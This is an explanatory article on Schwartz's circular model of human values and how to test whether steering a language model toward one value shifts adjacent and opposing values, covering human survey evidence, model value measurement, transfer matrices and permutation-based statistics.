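# Spillover across adjacent and opposing values when a language model is steered toward one human value

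## Schwartz's circle of values and the ways to change a language model's values

A language model's answers favor some goals over others, and developers and users can deliberately change these priorities. Often they want to strengthen one value without changing the rest. Suppose a user instructs a model to answer as a person who cares about power. The model then rates authority and wealth as more important, as the user intended, but it also rates other people's welfare as less important, which the user did not request. The second change is an example of spillover, which is any change in a non-target value caused by an intervention on the target value.

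Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, arranged the basic human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. If a language model's values are related as people's are, steering it toward power should also raise the values next to power and lower those opposite. Schwartz's theory is a natural one to test because so many researchers already use it. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, counted 34 articles that measured his values and ten that measured moral foundations, a scheme built on concerns such as care and loyalty.

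### What counts as a basic value

Schwartz defines a basic value as a goal that a person holds across situations and that serves as a guiding principle in life. The importance of each value varies from person to person. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a preference for blue ties. Attitudes and norms aren't values either, because they usually concern particular actions, objects or situations.

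Schwartz (2022) stresses that people order their values by importance relative to one another, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what they do. A value profile, meaning a person's or model's scores on all the values, is therefore useful mainly for showing which values take priority over others. Someone who gives every value the top rating reveals very little, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating before comparing profiles.

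Schwartz derived ten values from three things every society has to do: meet individuals' biological needs, coordinate social interaction, and ensure the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since groups do not last long if their members act on every impulse that might hurt others.

### The ten values in order

The table follows the circle, so the last row is next to the first.

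| Value | Goal | Typical survey items | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Equality, social justice, protecting the environment | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Helpful, honest, forgiving | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Politeness, obedience | Conservation |
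| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Devout, humble | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | National security, social order | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Self-enhancement |
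| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | A daring life, a varied life | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom | Openness to change |

The order of values on the circle depends on what happens when someone pursues two of them in the same decision. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's time. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty. Neighboring values share a motive. Power and achievement both concern social esteem, while security and power both involve managing threats by controlling relationships and resources. Self-direction borders universalism because both involve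 trust in one's own judgment and comfort with human diversity. The conflicts apply to single acts, and people do pursue opposing values at different times and in different settings.

Among the four higher-order groups, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement, and studies classify it differently. *SOLAR* (2025), which models the value conflicts of individuals, counts it as self-enhancement, while *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* counts it as openness to change. Results averaged over a whole group can depend on that choice.

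Conformity and tradition share one sector of the original circle, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values. Both subordinate the self to expectations that others impose. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz writes that conformity means submitting to parents, teachers and bosses, while tradition means submitting to religious and cultural customs. Because the two share a sector, the ten values lie in only nine directions, and measuring distance by counting rows in the table puts tradition and conformity too far apart.

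### Nineteen values, then twenty

Schwartz always regarded the ten values as convenient cuts in a continuum, much like the named colors on a color wheel. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, cut it more finely, into 19. They divided six of the original values:

- self-direction into thought and action
- power into dominance (over people) and resources
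- security into personal and societal
- conformity into rules and interpersonal (not upsetting people)
- benevolence into caring and dependability
- universalism into concern (for equality and justice), nature and tolerance

Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition were not split. The remaining two values, face and humility, are new. Face is the wish to maintain one's public image and avoid humiliation, and it lies between power and security. Humility is the recognition of one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, and it lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Tradition moved into the ring, between conformity to rules and societal security, though the authors considered its old place outside the ring equally plausible.

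Dividing Schwartz's ten values into 19 is useful when parts of an original value behave differently. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, people who valued societal security tended to see immigration as harmful, but valuing personal security did not predict this view. Steering a language model toward "security" could likewise mean steering it toward either societal or personal security. Researchers who prefer the original ten can merge the 19 back into them, with face included in security and humility in conformity.

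Work on language processing often uses 20 categories instead. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) wanted to label the values that written arguments appeal to. They compared the 2012 theory with three other value lists and a sample of their arguments, and ended up with 54 specific values, such as "be creative" and "have wealth", under 20 headings. Nineteen of the headings are Schwartz's, and the twentieth, "universalism: objectivity", covers being logical and having an objective view. Later works that adopt the scheme include *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025).

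Objectivity's place on the circle is less well justified than that of the other categories. Kiesel and colleagues put it between tolerance and freedom of thought because it seemed to fit there, and they acknowledge that its two values do not relate directly to the universal needs behind Schwartz's list. If a model's objectivity score does not change along with the scores of neighboring categories, the reason may be the category itself.

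### How psychologists found the circle

The evidence for the circle comes from questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate 56 or 57 items as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Each item is a word or phrase with a short explanation, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)". According to *Whose Values?* (2025), the original ten-value study used the 56-item form to survey 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries.

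Rating abstract nouns is hard for children and for people without much Western-style schooling, so Schwartz later developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, without using the word "values", for example a man who wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Earlier versions have 40 and 21 items. The current revision, the PVQ-RR, has 57, three for each of the 19 values.

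Multidimensional scaling turns the answers into a map. The researcher calculates how strongly the ratings of each pair of items correlate across respondents. A program then places the items on a plane so that those with more similar patterns of correlation lie closer together. For example, "an exciting life" ends up close to "a varied life" but not to "detachment". The researcher then draws boundaries around the items that belong to each value and checks whether the regions fan out from the center in the predicted order.

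Survey data roughly fit the circle. In 1994 Schwartz reported on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, with most samples made up of teachers or students. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. The order of the individual values was less regular. All ten values occupied separate regions in only 29% of samples, although in 84% every value had either its own region or one it shared with a neighbor. Schwartz also counted the swaps of adjacent values needed to restore the ideal order; ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. The fit was somewhat better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America. He concluded that the exact order is not universal and that the circle is a "reasonable approximation".

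The data have also changed the theory. Schwartz moved tradition outside conformity because it appeared there on the maps. In the 19-value study of 6,059 people in ten countries, benevolence and universalism unexpectedly traded places in all 15 samples, except that universalism–tolerance stayed next to self-direction in three of them. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the gaps between values may be unequal, so the value drawn directly opposite another is not necessarily the one it conflicts with most. The four groups are reliable, but the order of values within each group is much less so, and a test on a language model should not require more precision than the human data support.

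Some of the overlap between neighboring values comes from the questionnaires. Because these values are close in meaning, items written for one often partly measure the next. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies of the 21-item PVQ could separate only seven values and had to merge some adjacent pairs. The PVQ-RR does better. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found a Chinese version consistently measured all 19 in a sample of 9,590.

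All these maps are based on comparisons between people at a single point in time. In them, people who rank power high tend to rank benevolence low. Testing whether raising one value also changes the others requires an intervention.

### Three ways to change a model's values

A language model produces text piece by piece, based on the preceding text and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can change the text, the weights, or the calculation that combines them.

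Prompting adds an instruction to the input without changing the model, so the effect ends when the instruction is removed. For example, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave several models the PVQ-RR with the added line "Answer as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". They took the phrases from a different questionnaire so that the prompt would not simply repeat the items the model had to rate.

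Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, and the effect lasts. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with the answers the developer wants, and training makes such answers more likely. In preference-based fine-tuning, the examples are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training shifts the model toward the better answer and away from the other, so the rejected answers matter as much as the chosen ones. If a developer trying to strengthen the value of power keeps marking domineering answers as better than kind ones, the training pushes directly against kindness, and benevolence is likely to drop.

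Activation steering acts on the calculation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Steering usually adds a fixed vector to them while the model runs and leaves the weights as they were. If *h* stands for the activations at some layer, the model continues with

*h* + *αv*

where *v* is the value direction, the vector for the target value, and *α* sets the strength of the push. A negative *α* pushes the other way. One common way to get *v* is to run the model on text that expresses the value and on text that does not, average the activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. Anything else that differs between the two sets of text gets into *v* as well.

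### How researchers read off a model's values

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire made for people. Rozen and colleagues presented all 57 items of the PVQ-RR together and asked for scores without explanations. The main advantage is that the results can be compared directly with human data. But the ratings are self-descriptions, which may not match how the model behaves. The questionnaires and the theory behind them are also public, so the model's training data may well include both.

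Another method makes the model choose between two courses of action in a dilemma, or between two answers that express different values. These choices are closer to actual behavior, and they force the trade-offs between values that Schwartz considers central. The method also creates some opposition between values by design, because choosing one option always counts against the value behind the other.

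The third method lets the model write freely and has a human or another model judge which values the text expresses. *SOLAR* applied this kind of judging to comments written by people, using GPT-4o to name the values in them and then map those values onto Schwartz's list. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) measures values in debates that AI systems generate. Free text is closest to ordinary use, but the results depend on the judge. The first classifiers that Kiesel and colleagues trained in 2022 had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.25 across values, with 0.81 for the best value. Today's models are far more capable judges, but they still have to distinguish between values that overlap by design. If a judge mistakes some achievement for power, both will appear to rise even if only achievement did.

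## What the circle predicts when one value is raised, and whether it holds in people

The circular prediction can be turned into numbers. Give every value an angle on the circle, and let *d* be the angle between some value and the target. Then

change in the value = *k* × cos(*d*)

where *k* is the change in the target itself. The cosine is 1 at the target, 0 at a right angle to it and −1 directly opposite. If the intervention lowers the target, *k* is negative and every sign flips.

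The table gives the predicted changes when power rises by one point, under two arrangements of the values. In the first, the ten values are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart. In the second, which is Schwartz's original, tradition and conformity share a direction, so there are nine directions, 40 degrees apart.

| Value | Ten directions | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|
| Power (target) | +1 | +1 |
| Achievement | +0.81 | +0.77 |
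| Security | +0.81 | +0.77 |
| Hedonism | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| Tradition | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| Stimulation | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| Conformity | −0.31 | +0.17 |
| Self-direction | −0.81 | −0.94 |
| Benevolence | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Universalism | −1 | −0.94 |

The changes in the first column add up to zero, so the prediction is about relative priorities. Researchers should compare it with mean-centered scores (each score minus the average). Otherwise, a model that began to rate everything higher would seem to contradict the circle.

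The cosine comes from treating a person's priorities as a point on a plane, where the score for each value is how far the point lies in that value's direction. Moving the point one unit toward power raises the power score by one and changes every other score by the cosine of the angle between that value and power. If people are scattered evenly around the center of the plane, the correlation between any two values across people is also the cosine of the angle between them.

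In this picture, no value can change on its own, and opposite groups of values should correlate at −1. That is too strict for real data. *The psychology of romantic relationships* reports a survey in which openness to change and conservation correlated at −0.67, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence at −0.61. Correcting for the questionnaire's imperfect reliability strengthens these to roughly −0.8 and −0.7. Real spillover onto opposing values is therefore likely to be weaker than the table suggests, even if the circle is right.

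### What the numbers assume

The calculation assumes that the values are evenly spaced, that effects are symmetric (raising power affects benevolence as much as raising benevolence affects power), and that the effect follows a cosine rather than, for example, a straight line. Schwartz's theory requires none of these assumptions. It specifies only the order of the values and that compatibility declines with distance.

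The spacing of values around the circle affects predictions most for values near a right angle to the target. When power is raised, conformity should fall slightly if the circle has ten directions but rise slightly if it has nine, so a slight change either way is consistent with Schwartz's theory. A rise in universalism would be much harder to explain, because universalism lies opposite power, or nearly so, in both arrangements.

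The cosine shape has some support. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, point out that when psychologists correlate the ten values with something outside the theory, such as an attitude, the correlations often trace a wave around the circle. In one study they cite, readiness for contact with a dominant outgroup correlated positively with self-direction and universalism, and negatively with conformity, tradition and security. However, these are correlations across people, and they provide little evidence about symmetry.

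### How well the circle fits across cultures

Psychologists have tested the order of the values more thoroughly than the distances between them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) drew one map from the mean-centered answers in their PVQ-RR survey, giving each of its 49 cultural groups equal weight. All 19 values appeared in the theorized order. They then rotated each group's map to match the pooled one and calculated a similarity coefficient for each of the map's two dimensions. A coefficient of 1 means the patterns are the same, one above 0.90 counts as similar, and one below 0.85 counts as different.

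On the first dimension, which separates social from personal concerns, fit averaged 0.964, and all 49 groups passed 0.90. On the second, which separates growth from self-protection, fit averaged 0.930, and 40 groups passed 0.90. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85. Fit on the second dimension was better in countries with a higher Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.48). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that development gives people more freedom to choose goals of growth and expression.

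High coefficients mean that the groups resemble the pooled map, which is not an evenly spaced circle. The original values clustered within their higher-order groups, leaving wide gaps between self-enhancement and conservation, which face filled, and between conservation and self-transcendence, which humility filled. Security is therefore farther from power than achievement is, so if power were raised, a smaller rise in security than in achievement would not be surprising. Societal security also lay closer to the center than the other values, because it correlated more positively with universalism than its position implies.

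Rozen and colleagues used the same human dataset as a benchmark for language models, so a model that matched it perfectly would also reproduce its uneven spacing.

### From correlation to intervention

Even a perfect map of this kind would not show what happens when an intervention raises one value. Taller people weigh more on average, but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Similarly, if some families taught their children to prize both wealth and safety, and others taught them to prize neither, the two values would correlate even if changing one had no effect on the other.

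Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, object that researchers have verified the circle mostly by comparing different people's general preferences. They distinguish differences between people from differences within one person, and lasting value traits from momentary value states. These two distinctions give four possible structures, and finding a circle in one doesn't guarantee a circle in the others.

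Predicting spillover from the correlations requires a further premise about why values go together, such as that they share motives. Maio and colleagues reason that equality and a world at peace both express a universalist motive, so an event that makes equality more important should also make peace more important. The same event should make wealth less important, because wealth serves a conflicting motive, and should not affect politeness.

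Another possible premise is that pursuing one value obstructs another. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, imagine an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying satisfies conformity and security but violates self-direction. Someone who has recently come to care more about both conformity and self-direction will feel torn each time, and will eventually come to care less about one of them. The same goes for someone who has come to care more about conformity but less about security, its neighbor on the circle. Bardi and colleagues expect the pressure to change to come from repeated conflicts rather than a single episode.

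If values share motives, spillover should be immediate, but obstruction affects only an agent that has lived with the conflict for a while. A language model that fills in a questionnaire straight after a prompt has had no such experience. If its scores follow the circle anyway, something other than obstruction must be the cause, perhaps what the model learned from text by people who have lived with such conflicts.

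### Experiments that raise one value

The closest human counterpart to steering a model is an experiment by Maio and colleagues with 175 students at Cardiff University. Each student ranked 16 values, four from each higher-order group. The researchers then showed them invented average rankings for students at their university, with one group's four values at the top. The students read a flattering account of people who hold such values and explained in writing why their peers might hold them. A control group memorized terms from a passage about memory instead. All the students then ranked 16 different values, again four from each higher-order group.

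The new list is the best feature of the design because it kept students from simply copying the ranking they had just seen. None of the values in that ranking appeared in the final task. The table gives the average change in rank, with positive numbers meaning greater importance.

| Group promoted | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
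| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In every condition, the promoted group of values rose and the opposing group fell by a similar amount. The other two groups of values did not differ significantly from their levels in the control group.

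Nearly all of the loss in rank fell on the opposing group. Moving one value up a ranking always pushes others down, but if the other values had only made room, each of the three remaining groups would have lost about 0.8 or 0.9 of a place. The invented rankings had not suggested this pattern either, since they put the opposing values no lower on average than the unrelated ones. We can't tell from rankings whether students came to care less about the opposing values or only placed them lower.

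The experiment is also only a coarse test of the circle. Suppose the target is self-enhancement, placed midway between power and achievement. If the ten values are evenly spaced, security should rise by 0.59 of the target's change, tradition should not change, and conformity should fall by the same amount that security rises. The average change for conservation would then be zero, as observed, but it would also be zero if none of the three values had changed. Maio and colleagues analyzed only the four groups of values, so their results do not show whether spillover declines step by step around the circle. They also do not show how long spillover lasts, because the students gave their second ranking in the same session.

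### Does behavior follow?

Four more experiments in the same paper used priming, which brings a value to mind without trying to change anyone's priorities. Students unscrambled sentences or memorized word lists containing the relevant values, then did a task that seemed unrelated.

The experiment closest to the power example compared achievement with benevolence in 112 students. Those who had memorized words such as "ambitious" found more words in a puzzle than the control group did and volunteered less unpaid time to help the researcher. Those who had memorized words such as "helpful" volunteered more time than the control group and found fewer words, although the difference in words found was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07).

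The other three experiments set openness to change against conservation, and their results were weaker:

- With 58 students, a leaky pen and sticky crayons, those primed with security cleaned up sooner than those primed with self-direction. Neither differed from the control group at the usual 5% level.
- With 60 students and a quiz, those primed with self-direction asked to learn more of the answers they didn't know (46%, against 24% after security primes and 36% in the control group). The differences from the control group again missed the 5% level.
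- With 116 students, tradition primes made people less inclined to deny having negative traits, and stimulation primes made them more so. Neither affected how they rated themselves on positive traits.

These samples are small, and several well-known priming effects from that period later failed to replicate. The experiments also left out values at a right angle to the primed one, so their results fit a pair of opposites as well as a circle. The ranking experiment is the better evidence that raising one value changes others.

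### Value change outside the laboratory

In ordinary life, many things influence a person's values at once, sometimes in opposite directions, so those values won't necessarily change in an orderly pattern. Bardi and colleagues looked for such a pattern by measuring values twice in each of four groups, without trying to change those values. They followed 811 pupils, most of them at schools in Germany, for nine months; 129 first-year students at the University of Kent for a year; another 119 first-year students there for three months; and 135 Australian adults for two years.

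The researchers calculated how much each person's score on every value changed between the first and second measurements, then mapped the correlations between these changes, much as Schwartz had mapped the values themselves. In all four groups, the map roughly matched the circle, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence.

Individual values matched the circle less closely. Benevolence and universalism swapped positions in three of the four studies, as they did in the samples Schwartz and colleagues described in 2012. If that is their true order, benevolence lies directly opposite power, and its predicted change in the ten-direction table is −1 rather than −0.81. Some neighbors moved in opposite directions. Universalism tended to fall when self-direction rose, and in the three-month study changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated at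 −0.26. In the Australian sample, the social part of universalism moved with security.

The circle also accounts for only part of the change, since the map's two dimensions explained 33% to 36% of the variance. Two dimensions would explain about 20% even if the ten values were unrelated, and somewhat more in small samples by chance. Much of the remainder is probably measurement error, because subtracting one imperfect score from another magnifies the noise. Still, most of the change in any one value was specific to that value.

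Three of the four studies used mean-centered scores, so the changes had to add up to zero. Among ten otherwise unrelated values, this constraint alone produces an average correlation of about −0.11, which makes opposites look slightly more opposed and neighbors slightly less close. Bardi and colleagues reply that centering doesn't determine which values offset which, and they found similar patterns using changes in rank. Centered scores from a language model have the same problem and need a statistical test that accounts for it.

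These studies can't establish which value changed first, or whether one change caused another. Australians who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed their values more overall (a correlation of 0.25), and a single event may well affect several values directly. In *The dual route to value change*, Bardi and Goodwin list influences that could do this, including adaptation to new circumstances, identification with others and direct persuasion.

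When the researchers forced the map of changes into the theory's four sectors, the fit worsened most in the three-month study, where a standard measure of misfit rose from 0.15 to 0.23. In the nine-month study, it rose only from 0.068 to 0.074. This difference is consistent with people bringing their values into line gradually, as conflicts recur. But the two samples also differed in age, country and questionnaire, and the three-month group had only 119 people.

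## How to test whether spillover follows the circle

Researchers can easily steer the same language model toward each value in turn, always from the same starting point, and measure every other value each time. Psychologists can't do this with people, since they can't raise one value in a person, undo the change and then try the next.

### The transfer matrix

The results of such an experiment form a transfer matrix. Each row is a value the researchers steered toward, and each column is a value they measured. The entry for target *A* and measured value *B* is

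*T*[*A*, *B*] = (score on *B* when steering toward *A*) − (score on *B* without steering)

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built such a matrix for the 20 value categories common in work on language processing. They scored each value by giving the model questions with two possible answers and counting how often it chose the one that expressed the value. Of the 400 entries, 380 measure spillover, and the other 20 lie on the diagonal, where the target and the measured value are the same. They held out only about 20 of the 200 question pairs per value for testing, so single entries are noisy and only patterns across many entries are informative.

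Researchers should check the diagonal first, because it shows whether steering toward each value raised that value. If steering toward power doesn't raise power, a change in benevolence can't be an effect of higher power.

Each pair of values also has two entries, such as the effect of power on benevolence and of benevolence on power. The two may differ, so it is worth comparing them before averaging.

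### How mean-centering can create a false conflict

If steering raises one of ten value scores by 1 and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average rises by 0.1. Mean-centering subtracts that average from every score, so the target shows a change of +0.9 and every other value a change of −0.1. A researcher who looked only at the value opposite the target would conclude that it fell, as the circle predicts, even though its raw score did not change.

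A fall in opposing values therefore proves nothing unless adjacent values behave differently. In this example the neighbors also fall by 0.1, whereas the circular prediction is that they rise. The quantity to test is the gap between them:

gap = average change in adjacent values − average change in opposing values

Centering subtracts the same number from both averages, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Here the gap is zero. If ten evenly spaced values followed the cosine formula exactly, the gap would be 1.81 points for every point the target gained.

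Any test of spillover has to leave out the diagonal, which is the target value's own change. In the same example, correlating all ten centered changes with the ten predicted cosines gives 0.47, even though there was no spillover. Without the target, the nine remaining changes are identical, so the correlation is undefined.

Centering affects human data too. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centered ratings in six samples, the largest a survey of 54,673 Europeans. In every sample the values fit a perfect circle better after centering, and in the largest the misfit dropped from 0.101 to 0.045. Centering also changed how values correlated with other traits. In pooled results that they cite, power correlated with agreeableness at −0.25 in raw scores and −0.57 in centered ones. The circle also appeared in the raw ratings,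 so centering only exaggerates it.

Using only raw scores doesn't solve the problem either. *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* (Rudnev, 2021) points out that critics of centering rarely discuss what happens without it, and shows in a simulation that centering can recover people's values more accurately. Researchers should report both raw and centered scores and base their conclusion on the difference between them.

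### Row effects, column effects and two-way centering

The table shows an invented transfer matrix for four values spaced a quarter of the circle apart. Power is opposite universalism, and security is opposite self-direction. The entries are changes in percentage points.

| Steered toward | Power | Security | Universalism | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | – | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Security | +1 | – | +7 | +1 |
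| Universalism | −1 | +5 | – | +5 |
| Self-direction | +1 | +1 | +7 | – |

Row and column effects can hide whether spillover follows the circle, and they may do so here, where steering toward power raises the other three values equally. There is a row effect because steering toward power moves other values more than steering toward the other targets does. There is also a column effect because universalism rises by 7 points whatever the target is. This could be simply because the unsteered model did badly on the universalism questions and had the most room to improve.

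Two-way centering removes both effects. It splits every entry into four parts:

*T*[*A*, *B*] = overall average + row effect of *A* + column effect of *B* + residual

The row and column effects are set so that the residuals in each row and each column average zero. In the example, the overall average is 4. The row effects, in the order of the table, are +2, −1, 0 and −1, and the column effects are −3, 0, +3 and 0. Steering toward power would therefore be expected to raise universalism by 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 points. It raised it by 7, which leaves a residual of −2. Every opposing pair in the matrix has a residual of −2 and every other pair has one of +1, so the residuals show the circular pattern that the row and column effects had hidden.

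Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the row and column averages. This gives almost the same result with 20 values, but not with only a few, because each row and column is missing its diagonal entry.

Residuals are relative, however. In this example, steering toward power made the model more universalist, but less than expected. A developer who wants to know what else a change will do to a model needs the raw matrix, because two-way centering removes a general rise in all values, which also counts as spillover.

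### Scoring the matrix against the circle

The most direct test is to correlate the residuals with the predicted cosines. For 20 evenly spaced values, the prediction for each pair is

*C*[*A*, *B*] = cos(18° × number of steps between *A* and *B*)

A linear (Pearson) correlation measures whether the effects are proportional to the cosines, while a rank (Spearman) correlation measures only whether larger effects go with larger cosines. In the four-value example, the linear correlation is 0.47 for the raw entries and exactly 1 for the residuals, so row and column effects can more than halve a perfect correlation.

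Rank correlation is the fairer of the two, since the values in human data are unevenly spaced. In psychology, Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005) used it in *Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)* to compare theoretical distances on the circle with the answers of 1,896 Germans. Abootorabi and colleagues apply both kinds of correlation to the similarities between value directions inside a model, but the calculation is the same for a transfer matrix.

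For the transfer matrix itself they propose a distance-weighted score, which they call TWTM:

TWTM = average of (residual × cosine) over all pairs of different values

The score increases when nearby values rise and when opposing values fall. In the example, values a quarter-circle apart have a cosine of 0 and contribute nothing. The four opposing entries each contribute −2 × −1 = 2, and dividing their total of 8 by the 12 entries gives 0.67. The raw matrix would have given −0.67, because the general rise in all values lowers the score wherever values are opposed.

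TWTM depends on the strength of the intervention as well as the pattern of its effects. If steering moved all 20 values exactly as the cosine formula predicts, the score would be about 0.47 times the target value's gain. A TWTM of 1 point is therefore close to half of the maximum when the target gained 5 points, but only about a tenth when it gained 20. Dividing the score by the target's gain makes different interventions easier to compare.

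Another option is to average the residuals of all pairs at the same distance and see whether the averages decline. The idea goes back to Louis Guttman, who in 1954, as Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle explain, defined a circumplex as a pattern in which correlations fall with distance along the order of variables and then rise again as the circle closes. Abootorabi and colleagues call their version binwise monotonic decay:

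BMD-ρ = −(rank correlation between distance and average residual)

A score of 1 means that the averages fall at every step. If an experiment with ten values gives averages of +0.8, +0.3, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.6 at distances one to five, the third and fourth are out of order, so the score is 0.9. Averages a hundred times smaller would score the same, so BMD-ρ is useful alongside TWTM but a poor measure on its own. When the matrix is complete, every row and column contributes equally to each distance, so row and column effects can't change the score.

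A hierarchical measure ignores positions on the circle and uses only the groups. Abootorabi and colleagues give each pair of values a distance of 1 if both belong to the same family (such as the two kinds of self-direction), 2 if they share only a higher-order group, 5 if they have no clear relation, and 10 if their groups are opposed. They then calculate the rank correlation between the residuals and the negated distances. Since only ranks matter, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same result. If the average residuals for the four kinds of pair were +3, +1, −2 and 0, with unrelated values falling more than opposing ones, the rank correlation across those averages would still be 0.8.

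This measure suits the human evidence, in which the groups are more reliable than the order of values within them. But some values have more closely related values than others, so row and column effects don't cancel as they do in BMD-ρ, and two-way centering is essential. A model could also score well without any circle if its values formed four clusters in two opposing pairs.

Procrustes analysis compares maps instead of matrices. The researcher places the values on a plane according to the data, then rotates, flips and resizes this map until it lies as close as possible to the theoretical circle. The fit is

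*R*² = 1 − (squared distance that remains, as a share of the total)

so a perfect match scores 1. This measure can look impressive by chance. Take four points at the corners of a square and attach the names of the four higher-order groups at random. One time in three the order is right and *R*² is 1. Otherwise two neighbors have changed places and *R*² is 0.25. The average is 0.5, with no information about values at all.

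Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found much the same with real models in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. When they shuffled the labels of the four groups, *R*² averaged between 0.46 and 0.56, depending on the model. It averaged about 0.17 when they shuffled the labels of ten values. An *R*² of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that spillover follows the circle if the test uses four groups, but would be strong evidence if it used ten values.

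### Why ordinary p-values overstate certainty

A *p*-value is the probability of a fit at least this good if there were no real pattern. The usual formula for a correlation's *p*-value assumes that the observations are independent, but the entries of a transfer matrix are not. In a 20-value matrix, power appears in 38 of the 380 entries. If the questions for power are unusual, they affect all the entries in its column together, and if its value direction is unusual, it affects all the entries in its row.

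Abootorabi and colleagues calculate their *p*-values for value directions with the standard test, which treats the 190 pairs of values as independent observations. The smallest is below 10⁻¹³. Their best correlations may well still be significant under a better test, but 20 values can't provide as much evidence as a *p*-value that small suggests.

Permutation tests avoid the problem by treating the values, not the pairs, as the units. In the simplest, the Mantel test, the researcher calculates the correlation between the transfer matrix and the cosine matrix, then recalculates it after shuffling the names of the values in one matrix, moving each row together with its column. After many shuffles, the *p*-value is the share of arrangements with a correlation at least as high as the original. The comparison is fair because each shuffled matrix has the same internal dependence as the original.

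The number of values limits how low this *p*-value can go. Rotating or reflecting a circle of *n* evenly spaced values doesn't change the distances between them, so there are only (*n* − 1)!/2 distinct orders.

| Values | Distinct circular orders | Lowest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 2,520 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.000006 |
| 20 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

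Four higher-order groups can never give a significant result, however well they fit the circle. Ten values are enough for a strong test, and a computer can try all 181,440 orders. Twenty values have far too many orders to try, so researchers have to draw a random sample. With 10,000 shuffles, they can't report a *p*-value much below 0.0001.

The test also requires that the two matrices come from different sources. PRIMER-e's statistical software guide, *RELATE hypothesis test*, restricts a similar test to matrices that are "independently derived". A cosine matrix from Schwartz's theory meets this condition, unless the researchers moved a value to improve the fit after seeing the results. A matrix of similarities among the steering vectors doesn't meet it, because any flaw in the vectors will also affect the transfer matrix.

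### Testing the order without the cosine

Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie proposed a permutation test in 1987 that doesn't need the cosine formula at all. The researcher lists every prediction the circle makes about which of two pairs should be more alike. For example, power and achievement should be more alike than power and universalism. Ten values give 800 such predictions. The correspondence index is

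CI = share of predictions met − share violated

and shuffling the names shows how often a random order does as well. Tracey wrote a program for the test, *RANDALL* (1997), and recommended it for circular models. The version for the statistics language R, *randall*, has built-in predictions for six and eight variables, so anyone testing Schwartz's ten values has to supply their own.

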